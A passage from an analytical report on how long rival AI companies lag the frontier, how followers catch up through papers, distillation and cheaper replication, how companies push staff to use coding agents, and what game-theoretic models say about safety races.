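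| Best open-weight model | General | 3 December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| Chinese models | General (ECI) | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | April 2026 | 8 months | CAISI |

Much of the variation comes from the rules for deciding when a follower has caught up. For its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI resampled its benchmark data many times and refitted the index each time. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5 percent of those refits. This rule favors the follower and gave a lag of four months, whereas requiring a higher score outright would have given six.

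As a rough check, the average gap in that period, 8 points, can be converted into months. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the two models that fix the scale, are 20 points apart and were released less than 14 months apart. At that pace, gaining 8 points takes about five and a half months, which is closer to the strict figure.

The choice of tests matters even more. DeepSeek's own published results put V4 Pro level with American models that were about two months old, whereas CAISI's results put it level with GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and two of them were not public. V4 Pro matched or beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on mathematics competitions, but it scored 44 percent to Opus 4.6's 60 on a private test of rewriting programs in another language, and 46 percent to 63 on a partly private test of abstract reasoning. DeepSeek was more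 modest in its technical paper, estimating a lag of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). Epoch AI also warns that makers of open-weight models seem to tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks, so the true lag is probably longer than scores on those benchmarks suggest.

The lag also depends on when models are released. On 4 November 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. Raschka's figures for earlier releases are 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026. They show no steady trend.

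Other estimates show no consistent trend. Epoch AI's general estimate rose by a month between its two studies, while AISI's cybersecurity estimate fell from 6–10 months for earlier models to 4–7 months. AISI's later *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, on three new hacking exercises, and concluded that the gap had broadly held.

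Mozilla, which favours open-weight models, gives the most hopeful picture of their prospects in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Using METR's data, it estimated that they lagged closed models by 4.4 months and that their time horizons were doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. But METR's newer estimate of the doubling time for the best public models is 3.6 months, which removes the open-weight models' advantage in growth rate.

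*What comes next with open models*, a post in the researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, puts open models 6 to 18 months behind closed ones, a longer lag than most of these measurements. Lambert agrees that the lag has stayed remarkably stable, even though the companies behind open models have far smaller budgets. A steady lag of several months is hard to reconcile with the belief that followers drop out of the race. The capability gap can still widen, though, because everyone makes more progress in the same number of months as the industry speeds up.

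### How advances reach rivals

In the equation for two isolated companies, a follower with fewer resources falls further behind every year. The Chinese companies' lag has not grown like that, so they must be getting outside help or using their resources unusually well.

A rough calculation suggests how much help the Chinese companies would need. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, a ratio of about seven to one. Suppose research compute is split in the same ratio and the two sides have equal labour. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45 for compute, the Chinese companies on their own would progress 7^−0.45 ≈ 0.42 times as fast as the American ones, or about five months of American progress each year. Their lag, measured as the time since American models had the same scores, would therefore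 grow by about seven months a year. It should have grown by about 21 months between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, yet Epoch AI never found it longer than 14 months. On these assumptions, more than half of the Chinese companies' progress came from something other than their own research in isolation.

The result depends on its assumptions. National totals include chips that run online shops and search engines, and Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad. Some of the apparent progress may come from tuning models to benchmarks. But even if the true ratio of research compute were only three to one, the lag should have grown by about 14 months over the three years, so spillover would still have a role if the assumptions were moderately wrong.

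The oldest way for rivals to catch up is to read published research. A company that reads how a rival trained its model can skip the experiments that didn't work. Even an announcement without details helps, because researchers learn which approach is worth their time. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024 without publishing its training method in detail. DeepSeek-R1 matched their score 130 days later, and DeepSeek then described its own method in a public paper. Secrecy may have delayed DeepSeek, but not for long. Nobody seems to have measured how much papers generally shorten the lag. One way would be to compare how quickly rivals matched secret and published methods.

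A rival can distill a stronger model without knowing how it works, by sending it many questions and training its own model on the answers. Answers that include step-by-step reasoning are especially useful because the weaker model can learn the method as well as the result. But the rival can copy only what it thinks to ask about, and it can't start until it has access to the stronger model.

Given that delay, copying the newest model probably isn't the whole explanation. If Moonshot had relied on Fable 5.1 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, it would have had 64 days to collect the answers, train on them, test the result and publish the weights. It could have distilled older models over a longer period, but it would have learned less from them. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro was strong on familiar tests and weaker on private ones. One would expect that pattern from a model trained on another model's answers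 or from one tuned to public benchmarks, and CAISI doesn't say which happened.

Researchers who change employers bring unwritten knowledge, such as which promising ideas failed at large scale. The most suggestive case is Meta, whose Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, scored about ten points below Google's best model. Meta then set up a new laboratory and hired from rivals at great expense. A year later its Muse Spark scored 155, within three points of the leader, a gap of less than two months at the pace used above. But Meta also had more compute than nearly any other company, so it's unclear how much the recruits contributed.

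Money and access to Silicon Valley staff evidently don't guarantee a short lag. Amazon has plenty of chips and hires from the same pool of American researchers, yet Raschka put its Ergo model 175 days behind at release, nearly three times as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. One model is weak evidence, though, and Amazon may not have been aiming for the frontier.

Finally, rivals can catch up because repeating a known result takes fewer resources than achieving it first. Chips improve, training methods become more efficient, and the follower knows the goal is reachable. In Epoch AI's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 142 in February 2025 after training that took about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations. An updated DeepSeek-R1 reached the same score three months later with about 4.0 × 10²⁴, roughly an eighth as many. Kimi K2.5 later came within two points of GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the training compute,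 although Epoch AI calls its estimate for GPT-5 speculative.

This is the best-measured route, but the measurements don't separate its effect from other causes. They cover only the training of the finished model, not the failed experiments on which a pioneer may spend the most. DeepSeek may also have saved compute through distillation or its own inventions. A follower keeps saving after it has caught up. Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card lag the frontier by a year or less. It concluded that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage if its models stopped improving.

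### What could close these routes

A leader could keep more to itself by publishing less, hiding its models' step-by-step reasoning, and blocking accounts that seem to be collecting answers in bulk. The surest defence against distillation is not to release the model, but then it brings in no revenue from customers to pay for the next one. Staff are harder to keep. California law voids most non-compete agreements, so companies there have to rely on shares that vest over several years and on trade secret law.

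Some advantages may be harder to copy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) describes an area that closed companies could clearly dominate, possibly by training continuously on user feedback. A rival can copy a model's answers but can't see which ones users rejected. The newsletter also says the long-term outcome depends more on economics than on ability. If open-weight companies can't earn enough to pay for bigger training runs, they may fall behind even though they know how to catch up.

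Governments can restrict chips, which would make it more expensive for rivals to repeat a leader's work. Chinese companies had been able to use Nvidia chips without importing them by renting capacity in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

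Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A company falls further behind between releases, so longer intervals would increase Moonshot's average lag even if each new model came as close to the frontier as the last. If the interval rose from six months to twelve, its latest model would be six months old on average instead of three, which would add three months to the average lag. The lag would grow further if Moonshot also had to train its models with less compute.

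China's own data centers could not quickly replace the computing capacity that the Chinese companies rent. One of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI site, according to Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026). China has abundant electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

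The rule is too recent to have affected any lag in the table. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out before it took effect, and models that Chinese companies release in early 2027 may still rely partly on training done on rented chips. If compute mainly limits followers, their lag should start to lengthen some months later. If the lag doesn't lengthen, distillation, published ideas or Huawei's chips are making up for the lost compute, or the companies have found ways around the rule.

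### The models that outsiders cannot test

All of these figures date a capability from a model's release, but the leading companies use stronger models internally before they sell them, and they may never release some of them. Epoch AI acknowledges that this could make its estimates too low, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. For instance, Anthropic's partners used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws before the model's public release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

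The size of the error depends on how long each company waits. Let *m* be the lag between two releases, *h*_L the time for which the leader held its model back, and *h*_F the time for which the follower did. Then

true lag = *m* + *h*_L − *h*_F.

The lag measured from public releases is accurate if the leader and the follower wait equally long before releasing their models. If the measured lag is three months, but the leader waits five months and the follower waits one, the true lag is seven months. A change in the leader's wait can also hide a trend. If the leader used to wait two months and now waits five, while the follower's wait and the measured lag stay the same, the true lag has grown by three months.

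OpenAI also waited about seven months to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model in August 2022, so its lead in 2023 was probably longer than the 352 days on record. A long wait can also lengthen later lags, because rivals can't distil a model they can't access.

People who believe leads compound can therefore argue that the public record misses the lead they mean. A company would gain the most from an AI system that speeds up research by keeping it private. CFR suggests that the American lead may already be widening for this reason. The argument is reasonable, but it can't count as evidence that leads grow until someone measures the hidden gap. It also applies to rivals, which have unreleased models of their own.

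Measuring the hidden gap would require two dates for each important model: the day it was released and the day an internal version first reached the same score. The companies would have to run the same private tests with the same compute limit per task. An outside body could collect the results in confidence and publish them some months later, when they would be less useful to competitors. METR spent weeks inside Anthropic, which suggests that a company will accept such an arrangement, but a comparison would need at least two companies.

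Partial disclosure would still help. If only the leaders reported their dates, outsiders would know *m* and *h*_L. The true lag could be no longer than their sum, because the time a follower holds a model back can't be negative. The dates of released models would not cover systems that a company has decided never to sell. For those, the outside body would need regular scores from the company's best internal model, whether or not the company planned to release it.

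## How the belief drives the use of AI inside the companies

Someone who thinks early leads compound has a reason to use AI heavily before anyone knows how much it helps. A company that waits six months for good measurements loses whatever the tools would have gained it in that time. It then catches up if early leads fade, but falls further behind every month if they compound. Even a small chance of compounding could therefore outweigh a lot of wasted computing. Two likely side effects are that managers who can't yet measure the gain measure usage instead, and that staff produce more than their colleagues can check.

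Each part of this account can be checked against evidence, but the link to the belief is inferred. The competitive pressure that staff cited in the July petition concerns the pace of development, not their own use of coding agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* comes closest to making the link. It argues that even if Claude never learns to choose good research problems, the evidence "still implies compounding acceleration". But this claim is about Anthropic's own pace, not its distance from rivals.

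### Spending that doubles every month

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the API prices outside developers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that the median researcher used agents only modestly at the start of the year. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day, or about $150,000 over 250 working days, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000 a day. Until June, the agents ran for fewer total hours than the humans worked. By mid-August, they were running 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday.

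Spending can't keep doubling every month for long, because a year of doubling would take the median researcher from $600 a day to about $2.5 million a day. API prices also overstate what this use costs OpenAI, which runs its own models. Still, the company is willing to spend before it knows the return. Peter Steinberger, an OpenAI engineer, ran up a $1.3 million bill in one month by running about 100 agents on his open-source project. OpenAI paid the bill and treated it as a research investment, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*.

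Better models may explain the increase in AI use more simply than any belief about early leads. The median researcher's daily use rose from about $150 in early July to roughly $600 by late August. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, guessed that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* reported that nearly 98 percent of OpenAI's employees use Codex, the company's own coding agent, up from about 40 percent in August 2025. People who get a good tool for free will probably use it whatever they believe about leads.

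The belief could explain why OpenAI gives its researchers so much compute when chips are scarce and customers would pay for the same capacity. This is an inference, but OpenAI says it is developing automated research partly because such research could help make AI systems safe.

### How much of the code AI writes

Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its codebase in May. Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. In January 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had put the share at "pretty much 100%", as Fortune (2026) reported. The two figures differ partly because they count different code. The 80 percent covers only lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude, and some of the rest came from other software rather than from people. Estimates of 90 percent or more by Anthropic's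 leaders also include scripts and experimental code.

The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of productivity. If Claude wrote every line but took as long as an engineer would have, the share would be 100 percent and output would be unchanged. Anthropic also calls its eightfold rise in code per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity. In March 2026 it polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the real figure was somewhat lower.

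Anthropic says it does not reward people for lines of code. If so, it reached a very high share of AI-written code without making code volume a target, so a company does not need such a target to get its staff to use AI heavily.

### Rankings and minimum spending

Other companies did count usage, usually in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Using as many tokens as possible is called "tokenmaxxing". A Meta employee built a ranking called "Claudeonomics", which covered more than 85,000 colleagues and gave the top users titles such as "Token Legend". Munis (2026) reports in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* that Meta's staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The leading user alone could have cost the company more than $1.4 million. OpenAI also has a ranking, and its top user used 210 billion tokens in one week in March.

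Engineers told *The Pulse*, a newsletter about the software industry, that people near the top of Meta's ranking were producing throwaway work. One developer there blamed some outages on carelessly generated code. An engineer at Microsoft, which had a similar ranking, asked AI questions that the documentation already answered and had it prototype features that nobody planned to build. Salesforce showed its engineers the minimum they were expected to spend on AI, and some asked AI for whole products that they would never ship. Others looked up their colleagues' spending and aimed slightly above the average.

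The Microsoft engineer, who was new to the company and worried about job security, said, "I am conscious of not wanting to be seen as 'uses too little AI'". The engineer's competitive anxiety was about a career, and it raised AI use without any belief that Microsoft's lead would compound. The engineer also admitted to using the agent for jobs that would have been faster by hand, so the anxiety slowed those jobs down.

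Microsoft and Salesforce, which are not frontier companies, encouraged usage in much the same way. Managers there adopted rankings without a frontier lead to protect, which weakens the case that belief in compounding leads produced the rankings. One long-serving engineer at Meta suspected that the company encouraged heavy use because it generates records of people working with AI, which Meta could use to train its next coding model. If so, Meta was gathering data for the research loop, though the engineer said that nobody had stated this aim.

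Meta's ranking disappeared within days of the first press report. Meta said the employee had removed it voluntarily, but Gergely wrote that the company had abolished it. Meta still had a separate official dashboard for software engineers, and its head of personnel had told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" in 2026. Amazon also dropped its tracking after staff gave AI useless tasks, according to Fortune (2026). One of its senior vice-presidents reportedly asked them not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI."

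Shopify, which sells software to online shops, avoided most of this. It renamed its ranking a "usage dashboard", cut off access when someone's spending suddenly jumped, and had its head of engineering ask the biggest spenders what they were building. A manager can tell a useful experiment from a pointless one by reading the work, but not by looking at a token count.

Some executives justify heavy spending on AI by its returns. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said that his best engineer uses tokens worth as much as the engineer's salary but is "5x to 10x more productive". That doubles the engineer's cost, so the spending pays off only if output at least doubles. Bosworth's estimate is well above that, but it is his impression of a single exceptional engineer.

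### The METR trial and what followed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025), a randomised trial by METR, gave good reason to distrust such impressions. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from large software projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. Because the developers defined the tasks beforehand, they couldn't make AI look better by splitting the work into smaller pieces or writing longer code.

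Before they started, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 24 percent. Afterwards they thought it had cut the time by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer on average when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). Experts in economics and machine learning had also predicted large time savings.

Becker and colleagues did not conclude that AI was useless to programmers in general. Their developers knew the code extremely well and had to meet high standards, which left less room for AI to help. They mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now far out of date. The trial's lasting finding is that people can be wrong about whether AI helps or hinders them, even after weeks of experience.

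METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers now took 18 percent less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals include zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and put the overall time saving at 6 percent, and at 12 percent for tasks on which developers had expected AI to help substantially.

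METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. The trial was missing the people and tasks that AI probably helped most. Many developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot when used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged some developers.

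Other methods give higher figures but weaker evidence. One METR researcher used records of seven colleagues' Claude Code sessions to estimate how long their tasks would have taken without it. The estimated time savings were 1.5 to 13 times, which METR calls a soft upper bound because people choose to give agents the work that suits them. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, so the survey probably overrepresents enthusiasts. The gap between speed and value is still informative because the same people gave both answers. One possible explanation is that people use AI to quickly build things that have little value.

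### From more code to finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows their estimates for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a person, and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a pull request is a request for colleagues to accept changes into a project.

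| Stage of the work | Output as a multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the human work still needed at each later stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and this work, which means that more code is a poor substitute for it. They also found more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months.

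These results should make outsiders cautious about Anthropic's eightfold increase in code, since a much larger increase in code came with only 30 percent more releases. But Demirer and colleagues didn't cover software that companies keep for internal use. Researchers at a frontier company write much of their code to run a single experiment, and that code can be useful even if no one releases it.

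The arithmetic behind such bottlenecks is known as Amdahl's law. If AI makes a fraction *p* of a project *k* times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole project goes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

times as fast. Suppose that writing code takes 40 percent of a project and AI doubles its speed. The remaining 60 percent takes as long as before and the coding takes half of its 40, so the project needs 80 percent of its old time and goes 1.25 times as fast. Even if the code appeared instantly, the project would go only 1.67 times as fast.

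A company could get the same 1.67 by extending the modest doubling from 40 percent of the work to 80 percent. This is a good reason to try agents on many kinds of work, whether or not early leads compound. OpenAI's researchers have started to do so. They use agents much more than before for technical help and for monitoring experiments, though high-level planning is still a tiny part of what the agents do. The agents also need supervision. Over the six months before September, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its measures of agent use.

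### When checking falls behind

Faster coding can also slow other stages. In the example, suppose review takes 20 of the remaining 60 percent, and now takes one and a half times as long because there is more code to read. The project then needs 90 percent of its old time, and the speed-up falls from 1.25 to 1.11.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company under this pressure, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer gave engineers twelve months to double the number of pull requests they merged, and the company reached the target in the tenth month. Output hardly changed when the order was given. It rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI, and rose further as the developer used it more.

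He and colleagues' main estimate, which excludes changes that affected everyone in the same month, is that AI raised a developer's output by a factor of about 1.5. Without that adjustment the factor was 2.09, and some of the difference may also be due to AI, such as better models that the whole company used. The heaviest quarter of users tripled their output and light users gained nothing, but productive people may use AI more. The gain was 44 percent in newer parts of the codebase and a statistically insignificant 12 percent in parts from before 2022. The smaller gain in older code fits METR's early result for mature projects.

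A target like this gives developers a reason to cheat, and He and colleagues checked whether they had. If developers had split their work to inflate the count, pull requests would have become smaller, but the median size rose from 35 lines to 61. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. The target therefore did much less damage than the token rankings, perhaps because a colleague or a program has to approve a pull request, while anyone can waste tokens without approval.

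But approval became a weaker sign that a person had checked the code. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Developers didn't reverse more of their changes than before, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality but can't rule out slower damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to repair.

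Anthropic reports the same bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. Anthropic tried it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of claude.ai. The existing checks had missed all of those bugs. In Fortune's *Claude Code is writing all the code* (2026), Cherny said that several Claude agents working together "catch pretty much every bug", but Anthropic has not published a comparable test of that arrangement.

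The company in He and colleagues' study had no frontier lead to defend, so speed alone could produce all of this. The belief would matter if managers saw the review queue and refused to let it slow them down. That is plausible at a company that fears losing its place for good, but nobody seems to have compared how long such companies and others wait for human reviewers.

### The case for starting before the evidence is in

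Companies can have good reasons to adopt AI early even if leads don't compound, because people need practice with the tools and companies need time to change how they review and test work. IBM's *What is tokenmaxxing?* describes a similar assumption behind usage rankings, that heavy experimentation builds skill and uncovers valuable uses sooner. Results from He and colleagues support the point about practice, since a study that ended in the first month would have found a gain of about 12 percent and missed most of the later gains.

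Models also improve faster than researchers can publish. A company that read METR's first trial in July 2025 and decided to wait would have relied on evidence about tools that were already going out of date. Platformer makes the same complaint about productivity studies in general. The early stages of adoption can also be cheap. At the company in He and colleagues' study, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month. If an engineer costs $15,000 a month, a 6 percent productivity gain would cover the higher figure, though not the extra work for reviewers.

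The belief also requires early users' lead over late ones to grow. The model by He and colleagues allows a rough test. In its more cautious version, output rises by about 1.7 percent each time a developer's accumulated AI-written code doubles. Suppose two otherwise equal developers use AI at the same steady rate, but one starts a year earlier. When the later starter has three months' experience, the earlier one has fifteen and is about 4 percent more productive. Nine months later the difference is 1.7 percent, and it keeps shrinking. If both developers' use grew exponentially, the difference would settle at a constant size, so it would not grow in either case.

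This is only suggestive, because he and his colleagues treat the effect of accumulated use as a correlation, and their equation assumes diminishing returns. It also describes individuals, while a company might gain more by building tools that all its staff share. Even so, the gains from practice seem to justify starting reasonably soon, but not expecting a permanent lead. Some of the practice also goes out of date, as when the company dropped Cursor, one of its two main coding tools, in February 2026.

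Advocates of starting early rarely mention that it removes the comparison needed to measure the gain. METR struggled to find developers who would work without AI, and only 36 non-users remained in the study by He and colleagues after the last model release it covered. A company could avoid this problem by giving new tools to randomly chosen teams a month or two before the others. It would lose very little speed and would learn whether the tools help.

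### Whether customers adopt for the same reason

Some customer companies also fear being late, but they have been quicker to cut back when costs rise. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* (2026) reported that companies were cutting back by July. Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain, said that token costs at the large businesses her firm advises had been doubling almost every other month. In her example, a company that spends $200 a month on each of 20,000 developers pays $4 million a month. Uber spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months.

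Many of these businesses now look for ways to send easy requests to cheaper models. A company that expected early use to give it a permanent lead would have more reason to accept the cost. Frontier companies also have a motive their customers lack, because faster programming can help them build a better AI model to work with next year. When a bank's programmers work faster, the bank gets more software, but it still has to buy any better model, and its rivals can buy the same one.

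## Why it is hard to slow down alone

Suppose two equally capable AI companies each choose whether to develop slowly or fast. The risk of a catastrophe that wipes out both companies is 10 percent if both go slowly, 20 percent if only one goes fast, and 30 percent if both go fast. If they avoid a catastrophe, they split a prize worth 1 equally, unless only one went fast, in which case the fast company takes a share *s* and the slow one gets the rest. A company's expected payoff is its share multiplied by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe.

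| | Rival goes slowly | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Company goes slowly | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.8 × (1 − *s*) |
| Company goes fast | 0.8 × *s* | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 |

Going fast is better against a slow rival when 0.8*s* is more than 0.45, and against a fast rival when 0.8(1 − *s*) is less than 0.35. Both conditions hold when *s* is above 0.5625. Each company therefore does best by going fast if *s* is above that threshold and by going slowly if it is below, whatever the other does. If *s* is 0.6, both companies go fast and expect 0.35 each, although they could have had 0.45 each if both had gone slowly.

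In this example, whether two companies race depends on what they believe about *s*. Someone who thinks early leads compound will put *s* close to 1, and someone who expects rivals to catch up within months will put it close to 0.5. The risks are the same on both sides of the threshold, so the companies can fully agree about the danger and still race.

Above the threshold, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) defines this as a situation in which racing is better for each company whatever the other does, yet both are worse off when both race. Not everyone accepts that label for AI, and one LessWrong post is titled *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*. The label can fail if the example changes slightly. If one fast company is nearly as dangerous as two, so that the risk with one is 28 percent, then for any *s* between about 0.51 and 0.63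 each company does best by copying its rival. The companies will then go slowly if they trust each other and race if they don't.

Companies in a prisoner's dilemma can cooperate on slowing down if they face the same choice repeatedly, because each can threaten to race if the other cheats. The threat works only if they notice cheating and care enough about later rounds. But a company that thinks winning the first round will decide all the later ones has little reason to fear retaliation. The belief that leads compound therefore makes cheating more attractive and the threat less effective.

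### The first formal race model

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is an influential early model of a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster if the team wins. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so being more careful slows a team down. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing to a rival whose AI is safe, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

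Take two teams that can see each other's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *x*, the follower can just beat it by choosing a safety level slightly below *x* − Δ. The follower then expects about *x* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*x* if it lets the leader win. Overtaking stops being worthwhile when these are equal, so the leader can afford a safety level of

*x* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

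With a lead of 0.2, the leader's AI is safe with probability 0.4 if enmity is 0.5, and with probability 0.2 if enmity is 1. A close race between enemies is the most dangerous kind, while a leader who is far ahead can be careful with less risk of losing.

Armstrong and his colleagues assumed that the first powerful AI decides everything, which is the most extreme form of the belief that early leads compound. Their model therefore describes what would follow from that belief but is not evidence for it. They also found that extra teams can increase the danger and, to their surprise, that knowing more about rivals' capabilities increases it too.

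### How much the contest for the prize adds

In Armstrong's model the first team takes everything. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), lets the value of a head start vary. It follows three equal companies through a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its compute to spend on making models more capable. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous, so a slower takeoff is usually safer.

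A company's payoff is

(chance that nobody causes a catastrophe) × (discount for arriving late) × (Π*p* + *B*),

where Π is the prize for commercial leadership, *p* is the company's chance of winning it, and *B* is what every company keeps if all survive. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by e^κ. The number κ (kappa), the contest sensitivity, does the same job as *s* in the two-company example. If it is 0, the prize is a lottery and speed wins nothing. If it is very large, the first to arrive almost certainly wins. Gan uses 0.075 per month, so a company that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning instead of 33 percent.

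Delay costs a company money but removes some hazard. Gan asks how much hazard one more month must remove before delaying is worthwhile. For three companies acting together, the answer is the discount rate *r*, or 0.25 percent a month. For one company acting alone, it is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of companies and π is the prize's share of everything they stand to gain, which Gan sets at one half. The first term is 0.75 percent, because a catastrophe would ruin all three companies but each counts only its own loss. The second term is the contest, which adds 7.5 percent. A company on its own therefore slows down only if a month's delay removes about 33 times as much hazard as would satisfy the three together.

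| Scenario | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, with κ halved | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| They race, with κ at zero | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule may add at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

In this model, even without any agreement, companies that thought a head start was half as decisive would slow down about as much as they would under a rule that could delay them by a year (second and last rows). If companies overestimate what a lead is worth, good evidence about leads could slow them down as much as a modest agreement would.

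A company that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a rule that binds everyone. If one of the three companies cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. That drop of 18 percentage points is 27 percent of what the common rule would achieve, though it is still large for anyone who accepts Gan's inputs. But the cautious company would arrive about four years after its rivals, and by Gan's formula its chance of the prize would drop from a third to about 1 percent.

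### How far to trust Gan's numbers

Gan presents these figures as a scenario, not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. To set κ, Gan assumed that racing companies spend half of their compute on capability research and found the value that would make this their best choice, without using market data. At that share, a month's delay would remove 8.3 percent of hazard. Discounting and the shared hazard could justify ignoring only 0.75 percent, so the contest had to account for the rest. Gan acknowledges that the conclusion that the contest dominates each company's decision therefore partly follows from how κ was set.

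Companies might spend half of their compute on research for reasons other than the contest. They may think a catastrophe is much less likely than 75 percent, or they may need better models to keep this year's customers, whose payments Gan leaves out. When Gan starts from a 25 percent risk instead, the contest explains an average of 44 percent of the difference between racing and a common rule, down from 65 percent. If the starting risk were below about 12 percent, discounting and the shared hazard alone would push the companies past the assumed share, leaving nothing for the contest to explain.

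The benefit of slowing also depends on what people learn in the extra time. Gan assumes that a year of safety research cuts the hazard of every later model by almost two thirds. If people learned nothing from that research, a slower takeoff would only expose the world to dangerous models for longer, and even a common rule would not slow the companies down.

In the two-company example, racing starts when a head start would give a company a 0.5625 share. With κ at 0.075, that takes a lead of a little over three months. The median lead among public models since 2023 has been about seven weeks, which would give a share of 0.53 and so favour going slowly. But those leads arose while everyone was racing, and a company that kept going while its rival held back would probably gain a longer lead.

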